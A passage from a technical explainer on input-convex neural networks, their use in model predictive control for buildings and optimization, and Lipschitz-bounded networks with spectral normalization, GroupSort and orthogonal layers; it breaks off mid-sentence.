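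Starting weights that work well with clipping can fail with softplus. In an image reconstruction experiment by Siahkoohi, a softplus network did not train at all from Hoedt and Klambauer's starting weights. A likely reason is that most of those weights are tiny. In a layer with 100 inputs, about 93% of them would start where softplus passes on less than a twentieth of the gradient.

Siahkoohi's remedy is to add to each v the output of a second network that takes the current training batch as input. This makes v fluctuate from step to step, which can help stuck weights move again. After training, the second network processes a fixed set of examples once, and the result is an ordinary ICNN of the original size. On the image task, the method reached the same quality about three times faster than plain softplus. It made no difference where few weights got stuck.

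None of these methods helps if the target isn't roughly convex. As a quick test, Liu and colleagues recommend training three small networks before a large one: an unconstrained network, an ICNN on the data, and an ICNN on the data with the sign of the output reversed. If either ICNN is nearly as accurate as the unconstrained network, the target is approximately convex or, in the reversed case, concave.

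### Convex networks that break the sign rule

A ReLU network can be convex even if some of the restricted weights are negative. *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (Gagneux, Massias and colleagues, 2025) describes when this happens.

In a network with one hidden layer, allowing negative output weights doesn't add any convex functions. If a hidden unit switches on at a point where no other unit does, a negative output weight bends the function downward there, so a convex function needs that weight to be non-negative. Negative weights are possible only when several units switch at the same place, as in ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, and the designer can then merge those units. An ICNN with one hidden layer of the same width and direct connections from input to output can therefore compute any convex function that such a network computes.

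With two hidden layers, this is no longer true. The paper's example has two units in each layer. Let a = ReLU(x₁) and b = ReLU(x₂), and let

f = ReLU(−a + b − 1) + ReLU(2a + b − 0.5).

The weight of −1 on a breaks the sign rule. But 2a + b − 0.5 is always larger than −a + b − 1, by 3a + 0.5, so the first ReLU is never active without the second. This leaves three cases, and f is the largest of their three formulas:

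f = max(0, 2a + b − 0.5, a + 2b − 1.5).

Each formula is convex in x₁ and x₂, because a and b are convex and have non-negative weights, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. The −1 could break convexity on its own, but it only acts together with the 2, and their sum is positive. Gagneux and colleagues prove that no ICNN with two hidden layers of two units can compute this function, even with direct connections, although a larger ICNN can.

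At a point where just one hidden unit of a ReLU network switches on or off, each path from that unit to the output through active units contributes the product of its weights to a sum. Apart from degenerate cases, the network is convex exactly when this sum is non-negative for every hidden unit at every such point. An ICNN satisfies this condition because it makes every product non-negative.

Gagneux and colleagues also drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each of several small networks with two inputs. With two hidden layers of two units each, 1 in 64 random networks should satisfy the ICNN rule, but about four times as many were convex. This ratio grew with wider layers, although some of the extra networks may compute functions that an ICNN of the same size could also represent.

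A designer can't enforce the condition for this wider set by restricting each weight separately, because the condition depends on which units can be active together. A program can check the condition after training, but the number of linear pieces it has to examine can grow exponentially with the number of units.

### Materials whose energy must be polyconvex

In some applications, convexity expresses a physical requirement. Stretched rubber stores elastic energy, and the slope of that energy with respect to the deformation gives the stress. Engineers can train a network to predict the energy and then use the network to simulate rubber parts.

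Yang and colleagues use a polyconvex energy because it keeps the material's simulated response stable. Polyconvexity requires the energy to be a convex function of three quantities together: the deformation matrix, its cofactor matrix, which describes changes in area, and its determinant, which describes changes in volume. This is a weaker condition than convexity in the deformation matrix alone, which the energy can't satisfy. An undeformed block and the same block turned by 180 degrees both store no energy. The average of these two deformations squashes the block into a line, and convexity in the deformation matrix alone would require the squashed block to store no energy either.

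Their networks take as inputs two measures of deformation that are already polyconvex. For a strip of incompressible rubber stretched to λ times its length, the first measure is λ² + 2/λ − 3, which is 0 for the unstretched strip and 2 at double length. Because these inputs are curved functions of the deformation, the energy must be non-decreasing as well as convex in them. The weights in the first layer and the direct connections, which are usually unconstrained, must therefore also be non-negative.

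Yang and colleagues used a mixture model to represent a family of materials with different compositions. The model learns a few convex energy functions that all the materials share, and a separate unconstrained network turns the composition into a non-negative weight for each function. The weighted sum is polyconvex for every composition. They compared the mixture model with a single partially convex network that feeds the composition into every layer.

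The experimental data came from stretching six 3D-printed materials, each a different blend of a soft and a stiff resin. Yang and colleagues trained on five materials, predicted the sixth, and repeated this for each material with three random starts. For each design, the table shows the range of average results across six settings. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average stress.

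| | Mixture | Single partially convex network |
|---|---|---|
| Training error (RMSE) | 0.061 to 0.069 | 0.059 to 0.075 |
| R², held-out blends within the training range | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.38 to 0.89 |
| R², softest and stiffest materials held out | 0.85 to 0.93 | 0.37 to 0.71 |

The two designs fitted the training data about equally well, but the mixture predicted new materials much better and had fewer parameters. In a second test on simulated materials, the mixture gave reasonable predictions after training on 12 materials, while the single network needed 24 to be reliable. Both designs are polyconvex by construction, so these results support sharing energy functions between materials but don't measure the benefit of polyconvexity.

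Polyconvexity may also have limited the fit. The stiffest printed material resisted strongly at first and then softened, and neither design reproduced this. Convexity prevents the slope of the energy from falling as the first deformation measure grows, which makes such softening hard to represent. Other researchers have dropped convexity for this kind of model and required only monotonicity.

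## What do input-convex networks make easier in control and optimization?

An office has to reach 20 °C by 8 am, and electricity is cheaper before 6 am. Heating early uses the cheaper electricity, but some of the heat escapes before anyone arrives. Model predictive control (MPC) handles such decisions by planning repeatedly. Every 15 minutes, say, the controller measures the temperatures and uses a model to forecast how temperature and electricity use would respond to different plans, each listing the heating settings for the next few hours. It looks for the cheapest plan whose forecast stays within the comfort limits, and applies only the first setting before planning again.

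An eight-hour plan for 14 thermostats contains 448 settings, too many to try every combination, so a solver starts from one plan and improves it in small steps. If the model is an ordinary neural network, the predicted cost can have several local minima. It might predict a cost of €9 for heating at 4 am, €8 for heating at 7 am, and more for any time in between. A solver that starts near 4 am will stop there, because every small change makes the plan more expensive. If the forecasts come from an input-convex network and the limits are convex too, a plan that no small change can improve has the lowest predicted cost of all allowed plans.

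### From ReLU units to a linear program

Finding the lowest output of an ICNN with ReLU units is a linear program, an optimization problem in which the cost and all the constraints are linear. The linear program replaces each unit's equation, z = max(0, a), where a is the unit's weighted sum including the bias, with two inequalities:

z ≥ 0 and z ≥ a.

These constraints allow z to be too large but never too small. Since the weights on hidden units are non-negative, a larger z can never lower the output, so the linear program and the network have the same minimum.

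For example, let f(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 1) − x, with x between 0 and 3. The linear program minimises 2z − x subject to z ≥ 0 and z ≥ x − 1, and its solution is x = 1 and z = 0, where f is −1. If the weight were −2 instead of 2, the solver could lower −2z − x without limit by increasing z, although the network's true minimum is −7.

An ordinary network therefore needs a switch for every unit, a variable δ that must be either 0 (off) or 1 (on). If a always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, the constraints are

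z − s = a, 0 ≤ z ≤ Uδ, 0 ≤ s ≤ −L(1 − δ).

When δ = 1, s is 0 and z equals a, and when δ = 0, z is 0. This describes the network exactly, but the solver may have to search through combinations of switches, and the number of combinations doubles with each unit. *ICNN-enhanced 2SP* (2025), which uses ICNNs for planning under uncertainty, points out that the linear program needs neither the switches nor the extra variables s.

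Liu and colleagues measured the difference on a food-aid problem, where the task is to choose amounts of 25 foods that meet nutritional needs at the lowest total cost of purchase and shipping. A network predicts how palatable the basket is, and the score must be at least 0.5. Palatability turned out to be roughly concave, so they trained the ICNN on the negated score, which turns the minimum score into an upper limit on a convex function. The table gives solving times in seconds for a free solver, HiGHS, and a commercial one, Gurobi, with a limit of one hour.

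| Hidden layers × units | Squared error (×10⁻⁴), ICNN | Squared error (×10⁻⁴), ordinary | ICNN as linear program, HiGHS | Ordinary with switches, HiGHS | Ordinary with switches, Gurobi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10 | 9.2 | 7.5 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| 3 × 10 | 8.0 | 12.3 | 0.05 | 2.19 | 0.15 |
| 2 × 50 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 0.06 | over 3,600 | 54 |
| 3 × 50 | 9.7 | 10.9 | 0.06 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |
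| 2 × 100 | 8.9 | 6.2 | 0.06 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |
| 3 × 100 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 0.07 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |

Convexity made the larger problems solvable, but the ordinary network was more accurate at four of the six sizes, and the best ordinary network had a squared error 20% lower than the best ICNN. Liu and colleagues also solved the ICNN problems with switches, and Gurobi still needed less than 0.15 seconds for each. The solver first lets the switches take fractional values, which for this problem already gives the right answer if the network is convex.

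The linear program can fail when a higher network output would improve the objective or help meet a constraint, because it only requires the variable y, which stands for the output, to be at least f(x). For example, if f(x) = |x| and the plan requires y ≥ 1, the solver can return x = 0 and y = 1, although f(0) = 0. The same can happen if y is a revenue or has to match a fixed demand.

Liu and colleagues detect such cases by running the network once on the solution and comparing its output with y. If the two differ, they add an upper limit on y. Over a box of possible inputs, a convex function never exceeds the weighted average of its values at the corners, so those values provide the limit. The solver then splits the box into smaller ones, where the limit is tighter, until y is within 1% of the true output. A box with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners, so 10 inputs require 1,024 network evaluations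 and 25 require 33.6 million. The food-aid problem passed the first check, so it didn't need these corner evaluations.

### Forecasting several steps ahead

To forecast several steps, the controller feeds each forecast back into the model. If f(x, u) is the state after one step from state x with control setting u, the state after a second step with setting u′ is f(f(x, u), u′). This composition may not be convex even if f is. For example, if f(x, u) = u² − x, with x = 0 and u′ = 0, the first forecast is u² and the second is −u², which is not convex in u.

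The composition rule also requires f to be non-decreasing in the state. The function f(x, u) = u² + 0.5x meets this condition, and its second forecast, u′² + 0.5u² + 0.25x, is convex. An ordinary ICNN may not meet it, because the direct connections from its inputs can have negative weights.

Chen, Shi and Zhang (2018), in *Optimal Control Via Neural Networks*, make all weights non-negative, including those on direct connections. This alone would prevent a forecast from falling as a control setting rises, so they feed in each setting twice, as u and as −u. For example, |u| = −u + 2·ReLU(u) contains a negative weight, but with v = −u it becomes v + 2·ReLU(u). Both copies are linear in u, so they don't affect convexity. This duplication doesn't work for the state, because after the first step the state is a convex forecast and its negative is concave.

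Chen and colleagues therefore exclude models in which a higher state leads to a lower one later. This matters little for room temperature, since a warmer room usually stays warmer for a while. But it rules out a weight hanging on a spring, because the higher the weight is, the more its upward speed falls in the next moment. They acknowledge that their networks cannot represent all linear systems, but expect feeding in several past states to make up for much of this.

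Bünning, Schalbetter and colleagues (2020), in *Input Convex Neural Networks for Building MPC*, apply a small feed-forward network repeatedly instead of using a recurrent network, which has a built-in memory. They also require non-negative weights on the states and controls but don't feed in negated copies, so the forecast temperature can't fall when more heat is supplied, which makes physical sense. In the partially convex version, time of day and sunshine can affect the forecast in any way on their own, but they can't scale the effect of temperature or heating by a negative factor.

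To measure how this affects prediction error, Bünning and colleagues randomly split a year of data from a real apartment 100 times into nine months for training and three for testing. Their networks had a higher median error than the original ICNNs, both one hour and six hours ahead. This surprised them, because heated rooms are close to monotone. They suggest that the original networks can better represent heat from occupants and sunlight through the windows.

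*Input Convex Encoder-Only Transformer for Computationally Efficient Model Predictive Control* (Xu, Zhi and Jiang, 2026) extends Chen and colleagues' approach to the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Transformers use attention to weight past measurements, and attention multiplies learned quantities. A product of two convex functions may not be convex. For example, (x − 1)²(x + 1)² has separate valleys at −1 and 1. Xu, Zhi and Jiang compute both factors from the same non-negative number z, and neither factor can be negative or fall as z rises, so their product is convex. They also leave out layer normalization, a standard rescaling step that generally destroys convexity.

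### Which limits stay convex

An upper limit on a convex forecast keeps the problem convex. If two plans each keep the forecast at or below 24 °C, so does every plan between them, because the forecast never rises above the straight line joining its values at the two plans. A lower limit can make the problem non-convex. Two plans may each give a forecast of 20 °C while their average gives 19 °C, so a lower limit of 20 °C can split the permitted plans into separate regions, and a solver can get stuck in one that doesn't contain the best plan.

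Bünning and colleagues argue that a lower limit on a convex forecast is harmless if the forecast also never falls as a control setting rises. This is true for a single setting, because the permitted values are all those above some threshold, but not for several settings. For example, the function max(u₁, 0) + max(u₂, 0) is convex and never falls as either setting rises. It equals 1 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), but 0 at their midpoint, (0, 0), so a lower limit of 1 permits both plans but not their average. Chen and colleagues also put a lower limit on convex forecasts, so the guarantee of finding the model's best plan did not strictly hold in either study.

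Xu and colleagues keep the guarantee by dropping the lower temperature limit. They ran their tests in simulated summers, with a minimum thermostat setting. Overcooling in summer wastes electricity, so the cheapest plan usually avoids it, but a controller that cools the building ahead of an expensive period could still make it uncomfortably cold. Xu and colleagues also let the forecast temperature exceed the upper limit by an amount ε, with a penalty proportional to ε². The problem stays convex and has a solution even on days too hot for the cooling system to keep the building within the limit.

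In winter, the lower limit matters more, so a designer can train the network on the negated temperature, which makes the temperature forecast concave. A lower limit keeps the problem convex with this forecast, but an upper limit may not. To impose both, the designer needs either a linear forecast or two networks, a convex one for the upper limit and a concave one for the lower. The two networks may forecast different temperatures for the same plan. The electricity price must also not be negative, because multiplying a convex forecast of consumption by a negative price gives a concave cost.

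### Tests in buildings

Chen and colleagues simulated a 12-storey office building with 16 zones. They trained their models on ten months of data and tested them on two more. They planned six hours ahead and aimed for temperatures between 19 and 24 °C.

| Model | Forecast error (RMSE) | Reduction in energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Input-convex recurrent network | 0.054 | 23.3% |
| Ordinary recurrent network | 0.051 | 11.7% |
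| Linear model | 0.240 | 4.1% |

The two networks forecast almost equally well, so the difference in savings probably comes from the search for a plan. The settings the solver found with the ordinary network also jumped around from step to step.

In the same paper, an ICNN controlled four simulated robots better than an ordinary network did, and took a fifth of the time for one of them. This comparison is less informative because the controller using the ordinary network tried 100 random action sequences and picked the best. A gradient-based solver would have been a stronger baseline.

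Bünning and colleagues tested their controllers for five days in each of two bedrooms of an occupied apartment in a Swiss research building during the cooling season. The allowed temperature range was 22 to 25 °C by day and 22 to 23 °C from 10 pm to 6 am. The networks had four layers of eight or nine units, and a laptop computed each seven-hour plan in less than ten seconds.

The temperature stayed within the limits most of the time. On one day, high winds made the blinds open automatically, and the sun heated the room faster than the cooling system could cool it, even at full power. At other times, the controller lost its connection to the valves and the ordinary thermostat took over. In the bedroom with the partially convex network, the temperature met the lower night-time limit at 10 pm every evening. The fully convex network tended to cool its room more than necessary, but this comparison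 is weak because the networks were tested in different rooms and on different days. The tests show that the method works in a real home, but not how much energy it saves, because Bünning and colleagues did not run another controller under comparable conditions.

In two simulated buildings, Xu and colleagues compared their transformer with an ordinary transformer, an ordinary LSTM and an input-convex LSTM, a recurrent network from *Real-Time Machine-Learning-Based Optimization Using Input Convex Long Short-Term Memory Network* (2023). All four models used the same local solver, which stops at any plan that small changes can't improve. The table shows the results for an office in Greece with 14 thermostats. Solving times are for eight-hour plans. Bills and overheating are averages over eight planning horizons, from one hour to eight. A degree-hour is one degree above the limit for one hour.

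| Model | Squared forecast error | Seconds per plan | Daily bill | Overheating (degree-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-convex transformer | 0.033 | 20.5 | €19.53 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary transformer | 0.013 | 82.7 | €23.67 | 0.85 |
| Input-convex LSTM | 0.027 | 108.5 | €20.33 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.013 | 50.2 | €22.63 | 0.80 |

The convex models had at least twice the squared error of the ordinary ones, but average bills were 10% to 17% lower with them. Convexity did not always save time. The input-convex LSTM was the slowest of the four models because evaluating it and its slopes takes longer, but all four finished well within the 15 minutes between decisions.

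The evidence on cost is limited. Each bill covers a single simulated day, and the bills varied widely with the planning horizon. The ordinary LSTM's lowest bill was €16.59, only €0.21 more than the input-convex LSTM's lowest. In the other building, an apartment block in Spain, the four models' average bills differed by at most €0.40, but that building had no active cooling, so the controllers could do little.

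### Groups of buildings and power systems

Speed matters more when one plan covers several buildings. Xu, Zhi and Jiang (2026), in *Scalable Distributed Learning-Based MPC for Heterogeneous Consumer-Prosumer Building Aggregations*, simulated groups of offices, some with solar panels, that could sell electricity to each other. A single solver became too slow at six buildings, so they split the problem by building. Each building's solver repeatedly exchanged a few numbers with its neighbours until supply and demand within the group matched. If every building's problem is convex, this process converges to the best joint plan. For non-convex problems, distributed methods generally guarantee only a plan that small changes can't improve.

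A building should buy exactly as much electricity as it will use, but setting the purchase equal to a convex forecast generally isn't a convex constraint. To keep each problem convex, the formulation instead requires the purchase to be at least as large as the forecast. Extra electricity costs money, so the optimal purchase normally equals the forecast.

Coordination lowered bills by up to 9.6% when some buildings had surplus solar power while others needed it. With little surplus, the saving could be smaller than the variation caused by stopping the solver early. The buildings used convex models with or without coordination, so the saving came from trading. Convexity guaranteed that the exchange would converge.

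*Near-optimal Chiller Control for Demand Response using Input Convex Neural Networks* (Tian, Sun and O'Neill, 2026) uses an ICNN to run a chiller, the machine that cools the water for a building's air conditioning. The chiller's power use is not a convex function of its two settings, water temperature and flow. Tian and colleagues therefore found the best settings for each training case and trained the network to have its lowest point there, rather than only to predict power. In a simulation of a real chiller plant, the network's settings were about half as far from the best ones as the settings found by semidefinite programming, an established method that replaces the problem with a convex approximation.

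The network solved 891 cases in 0.11 seconds, compared with 17.6 seconds for semidefinite programming and 173 seconds for an exhaustive search. It was faster because it processed all the cases at once. Semidefinite programming was faster for a single case, so the network's speed is more useful to a grid operator comparing many scenarios than to the controller of one chiller.

### The best plan for the model

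Convexity only guarantees a plan that is optimal according to the model, which may not match the real building. In the food-aid problem, the solver found the cheapest permitted basket for both networks with two layers of 50 units. The ICNN's basket cost 0.5% less than the ordinary network's, but only because the networks classified different baskets as palatable enough, and the solver's results don't show which classification was right.

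Suppose an input-convex network predicts the cost of every plan to within ε. The plan with the lowest predicted cost then has a true cost at most 2ε above that of the best plan, because the network may underestimate the chosen plan's cost by ε and overestimate the best plan's cost by ε. For an ordinary network with a smaller error δ, the bound is 2δ + g, where g is the difference between the predicted cost of the plan the local solver finds and the network's minimum predicted cost.

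If ε is €0.50 and δ is €0.20, the bounds are €1.00 for the convex model and €0.40 + g for the ordinary one. The convex model has the better bound only if the local solver misses the minimum by more than €0.60. Apart from rounding and early stopping, g is zero for a convex model, but it is usually unknown for an ordinary one. Starting the solver from several plans and keeping the best result can reduce it. These bounds describe worst cases, and MPC corrects some errors by planning again at every step.

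In the office that Chen and colleagues studied, the two networks had nearly the same error, so the convex one was the better choice. The Greek office is a harder test because its convex models were clearly less accurate, but average bills were still lower with them. Neither result would carry over to a system that is far from convex. On a test surface with ripples, Xu and colleagues' convex transformer explained only 23% of the variation, because a convex function can follow the overall bowl shape but not the ripples.

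For small networks, a third option is to solve an ordinary network exactly. In the food-aid problem, the ordinary network with two layers of ten units was more accurate than the ICNN of the same size, and both solvers found its true minimum in less than a second, so the exact solution is clearly better there. In MPC, however, the solver needs a copy of every switch for each step of the forecast, so those 20 units would need 640 switches for 32 steps.

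Sometimes the true cost of a plan is known but slow to compute, so a solver can check the network's plan against it. In unit commitment, a grid operator decides which power plants to start before knowing exactly how much power they must supply. *Learning to Solve Two-Stage Stochastic Unit Commitment Problems with Quality Guarantees* (2026) uses an ICNN to estimate the cost of the decisions that follow. If those decisions include switching equipment on or off, the true cost is generally not convex, and the ICNN can only approximate it. The method therefore adds a correction stage that bounds how far the plan is from the true optimum, however inaccurate the network is.

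## How can a network's sensitivity to its input be bounded?

Monotonicity and convexity don't limit how strongly a network's output responds to a change in its input. In an ordinary image classifier, a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can change the prediction. A Lipschitz bound rules this out for all changes below a size that can be calculated from the bound and the classifier's scores.

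### From a bound to a certificate

An image classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest one. The gap between the two highest scores is the margin, and an attacker has to close it to change the prediction. The smallest change in the scores that does this, measured by Euclidean length, lowers the top score by half the margin and raises the second score by the same amount. This change has length margin/√2. If the list of scores has Lipschitz constant at most L, only a perturbation of at least the following length can cause it:

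margin / (√2 · L).

No perturbation smaller than this length can change the predicted class, so it is a certified radius. *Robust Image Classification with 1-Lipschitz Networks* (Prach, 2025) proves this for L = 1, and *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (Trockman and Kolter, 2021) gives the rule for any L.

For example, if the top scores are 3.1 and 1.7 and L = 1, the radius is 1.4/1.414 = 0.99. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, which usually range from 0 to 1. A perturbation of length 0.99 could change one of these numbers by almost its whole range, or all of them by 0.018, about 4.6 of the 255 brightness steps in a typical image file.

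The certificate requires only one run of the network. Randomized smoothing, an alternative method, classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a majority vote. This can take up to 100,000 runs per image, according to *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* by Prach, Brau and colleagues. Its guarantee also holds only with high probability. Neither method shows that the prediction is right, and a wrong prediction with a large margin also gets a large radius.

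Multiplying all the scores by 10 multiplies both the margin and L by 10, so the radius stays the same. Designers therefore usually fix L at 1 and train the network to produce large margins. Prach does this by subtracting an offset from the correct class's score before computing the loss, so the loss is low only when the correct class scores well above the others. An offset of √2 corresponds to a radius of 1.

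The certified radius also depends on how tightly the designer can bound L. Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023, *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*), so designers use an upper bound. If the true constant is 1 but the bound is 10, the certified radius in the example shrinks from 0.99 to 0.099.

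### Spectral normalization

Spectral normalization divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, so the product of the norms is 1. With activations such as ReLU, the network's Lipschitz constant is then at most 1.

Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) developed spectral normalization for training image generators in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*. In these networks, a generator produces images and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The generator learns from the slope of the discriminator's output with respect to the image. If the discriminator separates real from generated images perfectly, this slope can be zero, and the generator stops learning. Limiting the discriminator's Lipschitz constant made training more stable. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, generators trained without normalization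 collapsed early, while those trained with spectral normalization kept improving.

Computing a spectral norm exactly at every training step would be slow, so Miyato and colleagues estimate it by power iteration. Each round multiplies a vector by the transposed matrix and then by the matrix, rescaling it to length 1 after each multiplication. This turns the vector towards the direction that the matrix stretches most. The estimate is the factor by which the matrix stretches the current vector.

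Power iteration approaches a matrix's spectral norm from below, because the matrix stretches no vector by a factor greater than that norm. The table shows this for the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), the first layer of the two-unit network in the first section. The matrix has spectral norm 3.6180, and the iteration starts from the vector (1, 0).

| Round | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
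| 1 | 3.1623 | 3.8730 |
| 2 | 3.6056 | 3.6371 |
| 3 | 3.6178 | 3.6182 |

Dividing the matrix by the estimate from the first round leaves a spectral norm of 1.144 instead of 1. Ten such layers could stretch a perturbation by a factor of 3.8, so a certified radius computed with L = 1 would be almost four times too large.

Miyato and colleagues run only one round per training step, but they start it from the previous step's vector. Because the weights change little between steps, the estimate stays close to the true value. They measured the norms of seven convolutional layers, which mostly stayed within 0.05 of 1. But if all seven norms were 1.05, their product would be 1.41. An error of that size hardly matters for stable training, but it invalidates a certificate that assumes the product is at most 1.

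A designer can run many more rounds of power iteration after training to make the error negligible. Another option is Delattre and colleagues' Gram iteration, whose estimates approach the norm from above, so the designer can stop at any round and still have a valid upper bound. It starts with G = W and repeatedly replaces G with GᵀG. In round t, the estimate is the square root of the sum of G's squared entries, raised to the power 2^(1−t). In one of their tests, Gram iteration reached the limit of numerical precision in fewer than 12 rounds, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. However, Gram iteration has to multiply matrices together, whereas power iteration only multiplies a matrix by a vector.

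### The norm of a convolution

Convolutional layers slide a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image and compute a weighted sum at each position. This is a linear map, but its matrix is enormous. In an example from *Fantastic Four* (Singla and Feizi, 2019), a layer that applies 64 kernels of 7 × 7 pixels to a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has a matrix with 802,816 rows and 150,528 columns.

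Miyato and colleagues avoid this matrix by arranging the kernel weights in a much smaller one, with one row for each output channel (64 rows and 147 columns for the layer above). The smaller matrix's spectral norm measures how much the layer can stretch a single patch of the image. But the patches overlap, so each pixel affects many outputs, and the whole convolution can stretch the image by more than this norm.

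If the nine weights of a 3 × 3 kernel are all 1/3, arranging them in one row gives a vector of Euclidean length 1, so normalization leaves them unchanged. But if the kernel wraps around at the edges of the image, the convolution's norm is 3, because when all pixels have the same value, every output is three times that value.

Singla and Feizi prove that the norm of a convolution with an h × w kernel is at most √(hw) times the norm of the small matrix. The kernel in the example reaches this limit. They measured the layers of ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier. In its first layer, the small matrix has norm 4.1 and the convolution has norm 15.9. Dividing the kernel by 4.1 would leave the convolution with a norm of 3.9. Dividing it by the proven bound, 7 × 4.1 = 28.9, would be safe but shrink the norm to 0.55. For the other layers, the best of their four bounds was at most about 1.5 times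 the true norm. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) gives a more precise bound of the same kind.

The norm of a convolution can also be computed exactly. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) does this with a Fourier transform, which splits a convolution that wraps around the edges into small, independent matrices, one for each frequency. An n × n image with c channels gives n² matrices of size c × c, and the largest of their norms is the norm of the convolution. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) instead applies power iteration to the convolution itself. This avoids the error from rearranging the kernel, but the estimate still approaches the norm from below.

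### Why the product of the norms is loose

Even with exact norms, their product was above the true Lipschitz constant of the two-unit network, and the gap can be much larger in deep networks. Suppose one layer halves the second of two coordinates, and the next layer halves the first. Each layer has norm 1, so the product is 1, but together they halve every input. Ten such pairs shrink every input by a factor of 1,024, and the product is still 1. A certificate based on this product is valid but nearly useless, because the scores barely change with the image and the margins are tiny.

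Spectral normalization allows this because it fixes only the largest stretch of each layer. A square matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix. A layer with an orthogonal weight matrix preserves the length of every vector, so a chain of such layers has Lipschitz constant exactly 1, however the directions in successive layers line up. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs must map some directions to zero, but it can still preserve the lengths of vectors perpendicular to them.

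*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) shows that restricting weights in this way does not reduce what a network can represent when it uses its full permitted slope. If a network's weight matrices have norm at most 1 and its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, a designer can replace every weight matrix with one whose stretch factors all equal 1, without changing the function.

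### Why ReLU wastes the budget

Activations can also shrink distances, which is why the residual monotone networks use GroupSort, a sorting activation, instead of ReLU. The function |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0, so a network with a Lipschitz bound of 1 has to use its whole budget to represent it. A plain ReLU network computes it as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first layer maps x to (x, −x) and has norm √2. The output layer adds the two units and also has norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2. Dividing each layer by its norm gives |x|/2, which has only half the permitted slope.

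Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. Anil and colleagues consider networks that have weight matrices of norm at most 1 and apply a monotone activation to each unit separately. They prove that such a network must be linear if its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. With ReLU, the gradient gets shorter wherever a unit that the output depends on is inactive. If all of these units are always active, the network is linear.

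GroupSort avoids this loss because it only reorders the values, which preserves their length. To compute |x|, the first layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2. The activation puts the larger value first, giving (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the output layer multiplies the result by (1, −1)/√2:

(|x| + |x|)/2 = |x|.

Both weight layers have norm 1, so the product is 1. For x = −3, the hidden values are −2.12 and 2.12. Sorting swaps them, and the output is 3.

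With groups of two, GroupSort is usually called MaxMin. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) points out that sorting the pair (x, 0) gives ReLU(x) and −ReLU(−x). Sorting therefore keeps the negative part of x, which ReLU discards.

Anil and colleagues trained networks with a Lipschitz limit of 10 to recognise handwritten digits. The ReLU network reached a Lipschitz constant of only about 8 on the training data, while the GroupSort network came much closer to the limit. In the worst case, about 10% of the ReLU units were active on every image, so they behaved linearly.

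In another experiment, they estimated the Wasserstein distance between real and generated images of digits. This distance is the largest difference possible between a 1-Lipschitz function's average on one set and its average on the other. Apart from sampling error, an estimate from a 1-Lipschitz network can't exceed the true distance, so higher estimates are better.

| Activation | Spectral normalization | Orthogonal weights |
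|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| MaxMin | 1.36 | 2.16 |

Either change alone raised the estimate by more than 40%, and both together more than doubled it.

Networks that sort activations in larger groups can represent some functions with fewer layers. On a cone-shaped function of 512 inputs, seven-layer networks scored 0.49 with ReLU, 0.88 with MaxMin and 1.00 when the activation sorted the whole layer, where 1 is a perfect score. But Anil and colleagues found that sorting whole layers often makes training harder.

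### Building orthogonal matrices

An ordinary training step changes each weight separately, so it would soon make an orthogonal matrix non-orthogonal. Most designs therefore use reparameterization, computing the orthogonal matrix from an unrestricted one.

Anil and colleagues use an iterative method by Björck and Bowie, which in its simplest form repeatedly replaces a matrix M with M(I + ½(I − MᵀM)). This moves every stretch factor towards 1. For example, a factor of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one round and 0.995 after two. They use two or three rounds during training and 15 or more at the end.

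The Cayley transform needs no repeated rounds. It starts from a skew-symmetric matrix, which changes sign when transposed. Any square matrix V gives one, A = V − Vᵀ. The matrix

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

is then orthogonal. If A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), for example, Q has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by 53 degrees. The inverse always exists. However, the transform can't produce a matrix that exactly reverses some direction, such as a mirror image. Trockman and Kolter could have added such matrices by flipping the signs of some outputs, but this didn't improve their results.

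To make a convolution orthogonal, Trockman and Kolter apply the Cayley transform to each of the small matrices that the Fourier transform produces. For a 32 × 32 image with 64 channels, this requires inverting 1,024 matrices of size 64 × 64 at every training step. The resulting kernel can be as large as the image. The method doesn't directly work for layers that skip pixels to reduce the image size, because such layers have no inverse. For these layers, they first rearrange neighbouring pixels into extra channels. The basic transform also requires equal numbers of input and output channels, but extensions exist for rectangular matrices, including one in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025).

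The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is also orthogonal:

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …

Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) uses this series with a convolution in place of A. According to Prach and colleagues, it computes 5 terms during training and 12 for predictions. If A has norm 1, stopping after 5 terms changes the output by at most 1% of the input's length, and stopping after 12 changes it by at most a few billionths. Each further term requires another convolution, and training also requires storing the intermediate results.

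A block reflector (BRO) is the matrix

I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

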